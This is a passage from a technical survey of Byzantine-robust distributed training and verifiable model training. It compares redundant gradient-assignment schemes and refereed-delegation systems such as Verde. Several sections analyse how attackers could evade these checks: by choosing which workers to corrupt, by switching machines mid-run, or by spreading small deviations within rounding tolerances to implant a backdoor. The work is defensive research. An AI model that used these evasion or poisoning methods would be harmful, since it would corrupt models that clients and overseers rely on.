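
In the full protocol, the server first excludes workers whose answer has fewer than u supporters. It then computes the most divided files itself until no file has more than u dissenters. After each computation, it excludes the workers whose answers were wrong. Finally, it compares pairs of disputed files, as in the example, and computes only those that the comparison cannot settle.

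Attackers can prevent such deductions only if all of them hold all the disputed files. To force k computations they need k files that share at least uk workers. In a cyclic assignment like DRACO's, files further apart on the circle have fewer workers in common. If there are λ files per worker in the cluster, so that f = λK, the largest possible k is

⌊(q + u + 1)/(u + 1/λ)⌋.

Rajesh and colleagues prove that the server needs at most this many computations, or ⌊q/u⌋ if that is smaller, and that no protocol can guarantee fewer for this assignment. The next table compares the maximum number of server computations for ten attackers. The cyclic column assumes as many files as workers.

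| Copies | Fixed groups | Any regular assignment (Jain and colleagues) | Cyclic assignment (Rajesh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 12 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 13 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 15 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first extra copy has the largest effect in fixed groups, where it halves the server's work. The advantage of the cyclic assignment disappears with a few more copies and shrinks when there are many files. With 11 copies and ten times as many files as workers, the maximum rises from six to ten.

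Sending every copy of every result takes a lot of communication, so in a second protocol one worker per file sends its result and the others confirm or reject it with one bit. With 25 workers, 25 files, ten attackers and 11 copies, the server receives at most 34 full results instead of 275. But the other workers need to know what they are confirming, and Rajesh and colleagues do not count traffic from the server to the workers. For gradients, sending each result to ten workers would cancel most of the saving. The server could instead send a short cryptographic hash of the result, which each worker would compare with the hash of its own.

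Neither Jain and colleagues nor Rajesh and colleagues relies on results from earlier steps, so the attacker may again choose new workers at each step. In the first protocol of Rajesh and colleagues, the attacker can even switch workers during a step once all the answers have arrived, because the server then requests nothing more.

### More attackers than copies allow for

These guarantees no longer hold when a scheme built for q + 1 copies faces more than q attackers. Three attackers who make up a whole group of three can return the same false sum, so the server sees no disagreement and can't detect them. The way files are assigned to workers then matters again, because the attackers must control every copy of a file, rather than a majority, to corrupt its result undetected.

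The table below gives the worst-case distortion fractions for 15 workers and three copies if the server settles every visible dispute. These fractions were calculated from the assignments, not taken from published results.

| Attackers | Fixed groups | ByzShield's assignment | Aspis's assignment | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.009 | 0.27 |
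| 5 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.022 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.044 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.077 | 0.47 |

With voting alone, six attackers distort 0.48 of the files under ByzShield. If the server also settles disputes, the fraction falls to 0.12, well below the baseline. Every search exposes at least one attacker, so the server computes at most six single-sample gradients per step.

### Does such a server still need workers?

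The server needs far less computation to recompute disputed gradients than to train the model without workers. In the example with ten attackers, it computes at most ten gradients per step, while each worker computes 10,000. In a cluster of 15 workers with two attackers, three copies and a batch of 750 samples, the server computes at most two gradients and each worker computes 150. The server's maximum depends only on the number of attackers and copies, so it becomes negligible next to the workers' load as the batch grows.

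The workers can also compute gradients faster than under DRACO. If a fifth of a large cluster is Byzantine, using q + 1 copies makes the cluster almost five times as fast as one machine, compared with about two and a half times under DRACO. The method works even when most workers are Byzantine, because each file needs only one honest worker, but the speed advantage over one machine disappears as q approaches K. Gupta and Vaidya's vote among 2q + 1 workers still needs an honest majority.

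The objection is stronger when the server would struggle to compute even one gradient. A parameter server may have no graphics processor, and a large model may not fit on a single machine. In some networks, the gradient for one sample also depends on the other samples. ResNet-18, which many tests of replicated training used, normalises values across all the samples that a worker processes together, so the server has to recompute the whole set. To identify which worker sent a false gradient, the server also has to reproduce an honest worker's result despite differences in rounding between machines.

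Disputes also slow the workers down. During a search, each worker needs one coordinate of each of its individual gradients, but storing 150 full gradients of a model the size of ResNet-18 takes 6.6 gigabytes. A worker that kept only the sum must recompute all its gradients, so a single lie can roughly double the time a step takes. Attackers who can change which workers they control could do this at every step, slowing training without corrupting the model.

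Narrowing a dispute to one sample therefore keeps the server's work small only when processing one sample takes little computation. For larger models, Verde narrows disputes over whole training runs to a single operation, as the next section describes.

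## Verde: checking large-model training when one copy is honest

Verde checks an entire training run. A client pays several untrusted parties, called trainers, to run the same job, and gets the correct model if at least one of them is honest. If the trainers return different models, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and recomputes only that operation, so the referee can be a much weaker machine than any trainer. But this works only if honest machines return exactly the same numbers, and different types of graphics processors (GPUs) often don't.

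### From a whole run to one operation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed for ordinary computer programs, to model training. If two parties start a program in the same state and finish in different states, there must be a first step after which their states differ. At least one of them got that step wrong, so the referee only has to redo that step. Hofmeister and colleagues use similar reasoning to narrow a dispute to one sample, but their server still has to compute a gradient for the whole model.

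In training, the state consists of the parameters and the values that the optimiser keeps for each of them. Trainers send the referee a hash of the state, a short fingerprint that commits them to it. The protocol then works as follows:

1. Each trainer saves its state at agreed steps, called checkpoints, and sends the hash of its final state. If the final hashes match, the referee accepts the result.
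2. If they differ, the trainers send the hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
3. The trainers repeat the stretch of training before that checkpoint and save states at shorter intervals. They continue until they have narrowed the dispute to a single step.
4. For that step, each trainer sends one hash for every operation, in an agreed order. The referee finds the first one that differs.
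5. Both trainers reveal their records of that operation, which contain its type, its connections to other operations, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs.

If the records describe different operations, the referee checks them against the client's model. If the input hashes differ, it traces the input to an earlier operation or to the starting state, both of which the trainers have already agreed on. The referee recomputes the operation only if the output hashes differ. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee can also split a large matrix multiplication into smaller products that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

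A trainer cannot change its records between the two searches, because any change would alter the checkpoint hash. Each checkpoint hash is the top of a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes built from the records of all the operations in the preceding step.

With 8,000 steps and 20 checkpoints per round, for example, the first round narrows the dispute to 400 steps, the second to 20 and the third to one. Each trainer repeats about 420 steps, or 5% of the run. With 100 checkpoints per round, it would repeat about 1% but need five times as much storage. The parameters of Llama-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, take up 32 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, so 20 checkpoints need 640 gigabytes. The widely used Adam optimiser stores two more values per parameter, which triples the storage needed.

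### What one honest trainer guarantees

With more than two trainers, the referee settles disputes in pairs. If one trainer is honest, the referee accepts its model and exposes every trainer that returned a different one. Tolerating q attackers therefore takes q + 1 trainers, the same number of copies as when a server recomputes disputed gradients.

If the attacker controls every trainer, they can all return the same false model, and no dispute arises. If they return different false models, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the one that remains.

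The choice of trainers therefore matters. If 10 out of 100 providers are malicious and the client picks two at random, the probability that both are malicious is 0.9%. With three trainers, the probability that all three are malicious is 0.07%. However, an attacker who can take over any two providers after the client has chosen them always succeeds against a pair. Arun and colleagues also warn against trainers that might fail together, for instance because they use the same data centre.

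The honest trainer must also stay honest for the whole run. Suppose the attacker controls trainer A at step 100 and trainer B at step 200, but never both at once. The final models differ, and the referee traces the first difference to step 100 and rejects A. It then accepts B's model, which includes the false result from step 200. This does not contradict the guarantee, because neither trainer was honest throughout, but Verde is weaker against a moving attacker than schemes that settle disputes at every step. Comparing hashes after each step would close this gap but would take extra time. Hashing the parameters and optimiser state of Llama-8B took about 15 seconds in one test.

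### Why honest copies differ

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) shows how rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition, using the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in 16-bit arithmetic. Adding the first two gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format cannot represent and rounds to −65,504, so the total is 0. GPUs split long sums among many parallel units, and different GPU models split them differently. In another example, an NVIDIA A100 computed a product of two short vectors as 0.0020 and an L40S computed it as 0.

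This problem affects every vote on copies. Suppose five workers with different GPUs compute the gradient of the same file, and two are Byzantine. If the three honest gradients differ in their last digits and the two false ones match, the false gradient is the most common answer. In Verde, two honest trainers could dispute each other's results, and the referee would reject at least one of them.

### Making copies match exactly

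The simplest remedy is to use identical machines. Konstantinidis and colleagues found that honest gradients always matched exactly when workers computed them on ordinary processors (CPUs), but not on GPUs. *EigenAI* (2026), a system for checking the answers of trained models, requires all operators and verifiers to use the same GPU model. They must also use the same software. Yang and Deng (2026) point out in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that two programs for the same operation can each give repeatable results and still differ from each other. They built a tool that checks whether two compiled GPU programs always give identical results.

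Verde instead uses RepOps, a library that performs additions in the same order on every GPU. In a matrix multiplication, different entries of the result can still be computed in parallel, but each entry's sum has to follow a fixed order. This takes extra time compared with the standard PyTorch software:

| Model | GPU | Extra time for inference | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
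| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Two trainers of Llama-1B on A100s therefore use about 3.3 times as much computing time as one ordinary run. A cryptographic proof of correct training requires far more computation, which Arun and colleagues put at 10,000 or more times that of the training itself.

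Each test used 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU. None of the GPUs had enough memory to train all the parameters of Llama-8B at that precision, so the last row covers LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Large models usually train on many GPUs with 16-bit numbers. Arun and colleagues leave support for several GPUs to future work, and many GPUs don't follow the standard rules for 16-bit arithmetic that RepOps relies on.

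In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh let the GPUs differ but record how the trainer rounds. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds the results to 32 bits. Two GPUs usually round to the same number, but may not if the exact result is close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers. The trainer then logs which way it rounded, and an auditor repeating the run rounds the same way. This gave identical models on three types of GPU, for ResNet-50 with 23 million parameters and GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

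The logs take up about 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50, or roughly 7.5 terabytes for the full run of 100 passes over CIFAR-10. The auditor needed only about 25 of the logged choices per step. A dishonest trainer could make these choices in its own favour, giving it about two million chances over the whole run to shift a number by its last digit. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little freedom to implant a chosen backdoor, but leave a full analysis to future work.

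Badash and colleagues avoid slowing down the trainer. They worked out how several NVIDIA GPUs round and order their additions, then reproduced the GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU. All their tests succeeded, including multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. A referee could use this method to check a disputed multiplication if it knew which GPU the trainer had used. But it would not make two trainers with different GPUs agree, so Verde's search would still stop at their first rounding difference, even if both were honest.

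### Accepting answers that are close enough

The alternative is to accept small differences. Konstantinidis and colleagues treated two workers as agreeing if their GPU-computed gradients matched to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁵.

Grouping nearly equal gradients for a vote is complicated because two gradients can each be close to a third without being close to each other. With a tolerance of 10, 0 matches 9 and 9 matches 18, but 0 does not match 18. If the server treats a chain of matching values like this as one group, each additional attacker can extend it by almost another 10.

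A server with 2q + 1 copies of a file can take their coordinate-wise median instead of setting a tolerance. An attacker can then shift the result only within the actual rounding differences between honest copies. This does not help Verde or other schemes with q + 1 copies, where honest copies may be in the minority.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) combines tolerances with a search like Verde's. It sets a separate tolerance for each operation in a model, using two methods. One calculates the largest error that rounding could plausibly cause. The other measures the differences between four types of GPU and triples them as a safety margin. For language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the calculated limits.

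Yao and colleagues then tried to change models' answers by adding errors within these tolerances. Against worst-case limits, up to 59% of attempts succeeded on BERT-large, a language model. Against tighter limits that hold with high probability, at most 2.4% succeeded on Qwen3-8B and none on the other two models. No attempt succeeded against the measured tolerances, but applying them requires a committee with an honest majority to judge the disputed operation, so a single honest party is no longer enough. The tests also covered only the answers of trained models, where an attacker has one pass through the model to exploit, while training gives an attacker a new opportunity at every step.

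### A small bias repeated many times

Even a bias that stays within the tolerance can add up over a whole run. Suppose that the server accepts errors of up to 10⁻⁵ in a gradient entry, the learning rate is 0.1 and training lasts 100,000 steps. An attacker whose gradient the server uses at every step could shift a parameter by

0.1 × 10⁻⁵ × 100,000 = 0.1.

Random errors of the same size would typically shift it by about 0.0003, because their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps. Each false gradient passes the check because the server compares it only with other gradients from the same step.

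Training corrects some of this bias. If shifting the parameter raises the loss, the true gradient pushes it back. When the loss is x²/2, for example, the shift x stops growing at 10⁻⁵, where the gradient cancels the bias. But if the training data hardly constrain the parameter, little opposes the bias. A backdoor might exploit this, because ordinary data do not contain the pattern that triggers it.

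In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how large a harmful change has to be. In their system, a trusted execution environment (a protected part of a processor) recomputes sampled blocks of a cloud provider's work. With the 16-bit format bfloat16, rounding errors were about as large as the changes needed to alter a model's answer, so no tolerance could reliably separate the two. With 32-bit numbers, rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. Implanting a backdoor in the parameters took changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors, even in bfloat16, so an attacker could not hide one in a single block. But if a backdoor needed a change 1,000 times the tolerance, an attacker could spread it over 1,000 successive blocks, provided that training did not undo it.

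*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) addresses this problem by limiting the total deviation over a run. The verifier checks each step with a probability of 10%, and the trainer must commit to its result before it knows whether the step will be checked. The verifier also records deviations small enough to pass, so an attacker who deviates often will probably leave a measurable total. At a 5% risk of failure, the permitted total is 5.48 for the language model RoBERTa, 9.50 for GPT-2 and 2.51 for a model trained on CIFAR-10, in the paper's normalised units. The limit restricts how far an attacker can push the model but does not rule out a bias altogether.

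### Training on machines with many owners

Gensyn, the company behind Verde, already uses it in a product called Judge, which checks evaluations of models rather than their training, according to *Verde Verification System In Production*. For training, Gensyn proposes a check that needs less computation: one trainer does the whole job, and a second party repeats a randomly chosen interval between two checkpoints. With 20 intervals, a trainer that falsified one of them would escape detection 95% of the time. Gensyn relies on a penalty much larger than the payment for the job, which may deter a trainer that wants to save money but not one that is willing to pay to sabotage the model.

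Several projects that pool computers from many owners use safeguards other than replication. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an earlier volunteer run that admitted only approved participants and assumed all their gradients were correct. It also mentions a public run in 2025 that trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a much larger run that had no list of approved participants and let untrusted peers join and leave freely. They trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Each peer used eight GPUs and sent heavily compressed updates at long intervals. In its published form, Verde could not check such updates by exact comparison, because RepOps reproduces results only when the computation runs on a single GPU.

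When a machine joins *Agora* (2026), a system for open training over the internet, the system checks that it runs an unmodified version of the project's software and has enough memory and bandwidth. This takes far less computation than repeating the work, but it does not show that later gradients are correct. The operator can also restrict a run to certain GPUs, which would make it easier to compare results exactly if the project added replication.

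*SENTINEL* (2026) is designed for training in which each machine holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. Trusted verifier machines between them monitor these results without a full second copy of the model. In experiments, the method scaled to hundreds of workers and achieved F1 scores above 90%, which means it caught most malicious workers and rarely accused honest ones. It is designed to catch the attacks that harm training most, so unlike Verde, it does not guarantee a correct model when an attacker makes only subtle changes.

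## Overlapping data without a vote on each gradient

Rounding differences between honest machines matter much less if the server doesn't have to check whether two gradients are equal. The server can give workers overlapping sets of files and have each worker combine its results into one message, so there is no vote on each file for an attacker to win. DRACO's cyclic code also uses combined messages, but it needs 2q + 1 copies of each file to recover the exact sum. The three schemes described here use overlap to make honest messages more reliable or more alike, but don't recover the exact gradient.

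### Election Coding: a majority of majorities

In signSGD, where the server takes the majority sign for each gradient entry, a single false sign can reverse a close vote. *Election Coding for Distributed Learning* (Sohn, Han and colleagues, 2019) adds a second vote. The batch is split into as many files as there are workers. For each parameter, a worker computes the gradient's sign on each of its files and sends the most common sign. The server then takes the majority of the workers' signs. A worker still sends one bit per parameter, compared with 32 for a standard floating-point number.

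The deterministic codes guarantee the result that signSGD would reach without attackers, which is the majority sign over all files. With five workers, one of them Byzantine, the assignment is as follows:

| Worker | Files |
|---|---|
| 1 | A |
| 2 | B, C, D |
| 3, 4 and 5 | A, B, C, D, E |

Suppose most of the five signs are positive. Workers 3, 4 and 5 report a positive sign if they are honest. An honest worker 1 is wrong only if A is negative, and an honest worker 2 only if at least two of B, C and D are negative. These cannot both happen, because three of the five signs would then be negative. Honest workers therefore send at most one wrong sign and the attacker at most one more, so the server is right whichever worker the attacker controls.

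Sohn and colleagues prove that a code withstands any q attackers if and only if, in the closest possible votes, at most ⌊K/2⌋ − q workers would send the wrong sign if all were honest. They assume that attackers alter messages in transit and that the workers are trustworthy, but the proof allows any q messages to change in any way, so it also covers malicious workers.

The deterministic codes need more computation than DRACO. For 15 workers, the construction gives these figures:

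| Byzantine workers (q) | Average files per worker | Files per worker in DRACO | Workers that compute the whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 7 | 9 |

Because the server waits for every worker, each step takes as long as it would on one machine. Most of this time comes from limiting messages to one bit. With q = 2, each worker in DRACO's three groups of five could instead report how many of its group's five files have a positive sign, a count from zero to five that fits in three bits. A vote within each group would give the correct counts, and the server would get the same overall majority with five files per worker instead of nine.

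Knowing the assignment of files to workers doesn't help attackers while their number is within the code's limit, but it can help them beyond that limit. Suppose there are two attackers and the code is the five-worker one above, which tolerates only one attacker. If they control workers 1 and 2, the other three always outvote them, but if they control two of the workers that hold every file, they can reverse the result whenever worker 1 or worker 2 is wrong. For a parameter whose five signs are random, they can do this with probability one half, compared with three quarters without redundancy. In a test with two attackers, this code was still over 20% more accurate than plain signSGD, but Sohn and colleagues did not look for the most harmful pair.

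### Random codes and the test with four attackers among nine

In the random codes, the server gives each file to each worker independently with probability p. The guarantee requires p to be at least 2√(C ln K/K), where the constant C sets how reliable each worker must be. For K = 40 workers and C = 1, this minimum is 0.61, and at that value each worker computes about 24 of the 40 files. For this cluster, Sohn and colleagues report that eight attackers cause a wrong sign with probability below 1%. They assume files of 128 samples and a gradient entry as large as the standard deviation between single samples.

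The proof assumes that the workers' errors are independent, although workers that share files tend to be wrong together. It also does not cover an attacker that chooses which workers to control after seeing the random assignment.

A simpler, unpublished argument avoids both problems. With eight attackers among 40 workers, the server can be wrong only if at least 12 workers would have sent the wrong sign if all 40 were honest. By the paper's lemma, an honest worker is wrong with a probability of at most 0.55%, so on average at most 0.22 of the 40 would be wrong. The probability that 12 or more would be wrong is then at most 0.22/12, or about 1.8%. This bound holds whichever eight workers the attacker controls, so knowing the assignment helps the attacker very little when each worker holds this many files.

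The experiments used far fewer files, usually two or three per worker. For nine workers, the formula would give p = 0.99, or almost the whole batch. The guarantee does not cover loads as small as those in the experiments, where the attacker's choice may matter much more.

In their hardest test, Sohn and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with nine workers, four of them Byzantine, the most that leaves an honest majority. The Byzantine workers reversed their signs. The supplement to the published version (2020) reports that a random code was over 20% more accurate than signSGD without redundancy. If all four attackers send the wrong sign, the server is right only when all five honest workers are right. Suppose the sign from one file is correct 80% of the time. Five workers with one file each are then all correct in 33% of cases. If each takes the majority of three files, this rises to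 58%, ignoring any files that they share. Redundancy therefore helped even at this limit, but the attackers were an arbitrary set of workers, not the set that would do the most damage under that assignment of files.

With three attackers among nine workers, a random code with two files per worker reached 88% accuracy in 609 minutes. Plain signSGD took 750 minutes to reach 79% and never reached 88%. When Sohn and colleagues halved the samples per file, workers did only 1.25 or 1.5 times the usual computation, and the code still led by 20 to 30%. With 15 workers, random codes also beat the coordinate-wise median of full gradients, which uses 32 times as much communication.

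Even a perfect vote on signs loses information. If three files have gradients of −1, −1 and 5, the majority is negative but the sum is positive. Sohn and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that gradient noise is symmetric. They also prove that with random codes the average gradient shrinks to zero as training continues, but the proof requires each gradient entry to be large enough compared with the noise. In the cluster of 40 with eight attackers, each entry must be at least about 1.4 times the standard deviation between files. Entries become smaller than this near a minimum, so the theorem does not rule out a remaining error.

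### Why robust aggregation leaves an error

The other two schemes send whole gradients and rely on a robust rule such as the median or trimmed mean. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, analysed the limits of such rules without redundancy. They describe a rule by a number κ such that the squared distance between the rule's output and the mean of the honest messages is at most κ times the average squared distance of honest messages from that mean. With q attackers among K workers, no rule can have κ below q/(K − 2q), which is one third for 20 attackers among 100 workers.

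If the workers' data differ, their gradients differ even where the overall gradient is zero. Let G² bound the average squared difference. In Ruan and colleagues' simplest case, the average squared gradient stops falling at a level of order κG², however long training runs. They prove a matching lower bound, so a better analysis could not remove this error.

Random batches add a second error, which workers can reduce with local momentum. Each worker sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of only the latest one, so the noise largely cancels. Momentum does not help with lasting differences between workers' data. It also relies on the same workers staying honest, since an attacker that moves to new machines could leave false values in the running averages on the old ones.

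### Coded robust aggregation

Overlap reduces the differences between honest messages before the robust rule sees them. In *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Li, Xiao and Skoglund, 2025), each worker holds l of the f files, and any two workers share l²/f of them. If file k has rₖ copies and gradient gₖ, a worker sends the sum of

gₖ/rₖ

over its files. The messages from all K workers would then add up to the exact sum of the gradients. The server cannot read off that sum when some messages are false, so it applies a robust rule to all of them.

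For example, suppose three files have gradients of 1, 5 and 9. If three workers hold one file each, they send these values. If each worker instead holds a different pair of files, every file has two copies, and the workers send the averages of their pairs, which are 3, 5 and 7. The total is still 15, but the range has halved, so a forged value must be closer to the honest ones to go unnoticed. If every worker held all the files, all honest workers would send the same value.

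The convergence theorem assumes a smooth loss with a lower bound, and file gradients that lie within a distance β of their mean. The robust rule's output must lie within C times the largest distance between an honest message and the honest mean. If all files have about the same number of copies and C(1 − l/f) is below 1/(2√2), or 0.35, the average squared gradient approaches a limit at a rate of 1/√T over T steps. Measured per file, the limit is

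β² · √2·C(1 − l/f) / (1 − 2√2·C(1 − l/f)).

The limit is zero only if every worker holds every file or all files have the same gradient. For the geometric median with 20% of workers Byzantine, C is 2.67, so the condition requires each worker to hold at least 87% of the files. The limit is about 1.5β² if each worker holds 90% of the files, and 0.3β² if each holds 95%. The bound is weak because it allows for the differences between files adding up in the worst way, but in practice they partly cancel.

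### Choosing workers to silence a file

Li, Xiao and Skoglund assume that a random set of workers is Byzantine at each step. They call this the strongest form of attack because the server cannot collect evidence against any worker. However, this assumption excludes an attacker who chooses which workers to corrupt based on the files they hold.

Such an attacker can keep a file's gradient out of all the honest messages. In one of the paper's experiments, 100 workers each held 10 of 100 files, so a file had about ten copies. An attacker with 20 workers could control all ten that held a certain file, while 20 workers chosen at random would include all ten with a probability of about one in 100 million.

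The damage from this choice is limited. Let α be the Byzantine share of the workers. The mean over all workers' true messages is the exact gradient divided by K, so leaving out the Byzantine workers moves the mean by at most α times the largest distance between two true messages. The robust rule can add an error of C times that distance. A result of the same form should therefore hold for chosen attackers with C + α in place of C. With the geometric median and 20% Byzantine workers, the constant rises from 2.67 to 2.87. This extension is not in the paper, and it requires every file to have at least one copy.

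Overlap also gives attackers more information. With random assignment, 20 attackers holding 10 files each together hold about 88 of the 100 files, compared with 20 in the baseline. They can therefore estimate the honest mean more accurately when they prepare a forgery such as ALIE. The extra information doesn't help an omniscient attacker, who already knows the mean.

### Experiments with coded gradients

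Li, Xiao and Skoglund first tested their scheme on linear regression, with 100 workers and 1,000 files of one sample each. Each worker held 40 files, and attackers reversed their messages. With 20% of workers Byzantine, the coded scheme reached a lower loss than robust rules without redundancy. It also beat a baseline in which the server was given the identities of the Byzantine workers and ignored them, because ignoring them also lost their data. With 10% of workers Byzantine, the coded scheme did almost as well as training without attackers.

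Exact recovery with q + 1 copies would have needed 110 files per worker in the last case, so the coded scheme used less than half the computation. But with random assignment and an average of four copies per file, about 17 of the 1,000 files would have had no copy. The convergence bound divides by the smallest number of copies, so it would not apply.

The second set of experiments trained a network on MNIST with 100 workers, 20% of them Byzantine. The data was divided into 100 files, and each worker received 10. The server used the coordinate-wise median. When each file contained only one kind of digit, the median without redundancy did worse than plain averaging, while the coded scheme did best. A server that holds all the data could avoid much of this problem by shuffling the samples before dividing them into files. Only random differences between files would remain, and local momentum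 can reduce those without making each worker compute ten times as many gradients.

All these tests used reversed gradients. ALIE would have been a more direct test, because it keeps malicious gradients within the spread of the honest ones, and overlap is meant to reduce that spread.

### Cyclic assignments drawn anew at every step

In *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026) changed how files are assigned to workers. Their scheme, LAD, has as many files as workers, and every worker stores the whole training set. At each step the server arranges the files in a circle in random order, assigns workers to random positions on it, and gives each worker l consecutive files. Each worker sends the average of its l gradients, and the server applies a robust rule to these averages.

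The fresh draw allows a sharper analysis. On average over the draws, the squared distance between an honest message and the mean file gradient is at most

β²(K − l)/(l(K − 1)),

where β² now bounds the average squared distance of the file gradients from their mean. With 100 workers and ten files each, this is 0.09β².

The convergence theorem assumes a smooth loss and q < K/2. With a constant learning rate, one part of the bound falls as 1/T and the other remains. The next table, calculated from the paper's formulas, gives the remaining part per file as the learning rate approaches zero. It assumes 100 workers, 35 of them Byzantine, and a rule with κ = 1.5.

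| Files per worker (l) | Squared distance from the mean (in β²) | Remaining error bound (in β²) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | theorem does not apply |
| 4 | 0.24 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Li, Allouah and colleagues show that the error falls as workers compute more files. They also state that three files per worker are enough to get a lower error in this setting than a robust rule gets without redundancy. Their result does not establish this, because the comparison leaves out constant factors and the theorem's condition fails with three files.

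As with reshuffled groups in DETOX, the fresh draw gives no protection against an attacker that can switch workers afterwards. With three files per worker, such an attacker could take 20 consecutive workers around the circle, which hold every copy of 18 files. A random set of 20 holds every copy of only 0.7 files on average. With 20 files per worker, 20 consecutive workers hold every copy of only one file. Overlap still helps, because 20 attackers in the baseline always hold every copy of 20 files. The limit of α times the largest distance between true messages applies here too.

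The experiments used linear regression with 100 workers and 100 samples, one per file. Twenty Byzantine workers multiplied their messages by −2. With 20 files per worker, LAD came very close to DRACO, which needed 41. But if the server can recompute disputed gradients, 21 copies are enough for exact recovery, so each worker computes only one fewer gradient with LAD than with that approach.

The test also depended on a mild attack. The server used a trimmed mean with a parameter of 0.1. If this is the share of values dropped at each end, and 20 attackers all sent the same enormous value, ten of those values would remain in the average.

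### Adding compression

In the compressed version, Com-LAD, each worker shortens its combined message before sending it. One method sets randomly chosen entries to zero and scales up the rest, so that the message is correct on average. Another randomly rounds each entry up or down to one of two values.

Compression adds differences between honest messages because each worker makes its own random choices. Even if every worker computed the whole batch, the messages would not match, so the theorem leaves an error that full redundancy cannot remove. If each worker sends 30 of 100 entries, about 70% of the values for any parameter are zero, so a robust rule such as the coordinate-wise median would nearly always return zero and the model would hardly move.

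Li, Allouah and colleagues tested this level of compression with 30 attackers among 100 workers and three files per worker. Their theorem does not cover this test, because with 30 attackers it requires workers to send at least three quarters of the entries, even if each worker computes the whole batch.

Com-LAD did best when the server first replaced each message with an average of its nearest neighbours and then took a trimmed mean. With the trimmed mean alone, Com-LAD did better than a trimmed mean without redundancy, but slightly worse than an existing method that used no redundancy and filtered compressed messages by their length.
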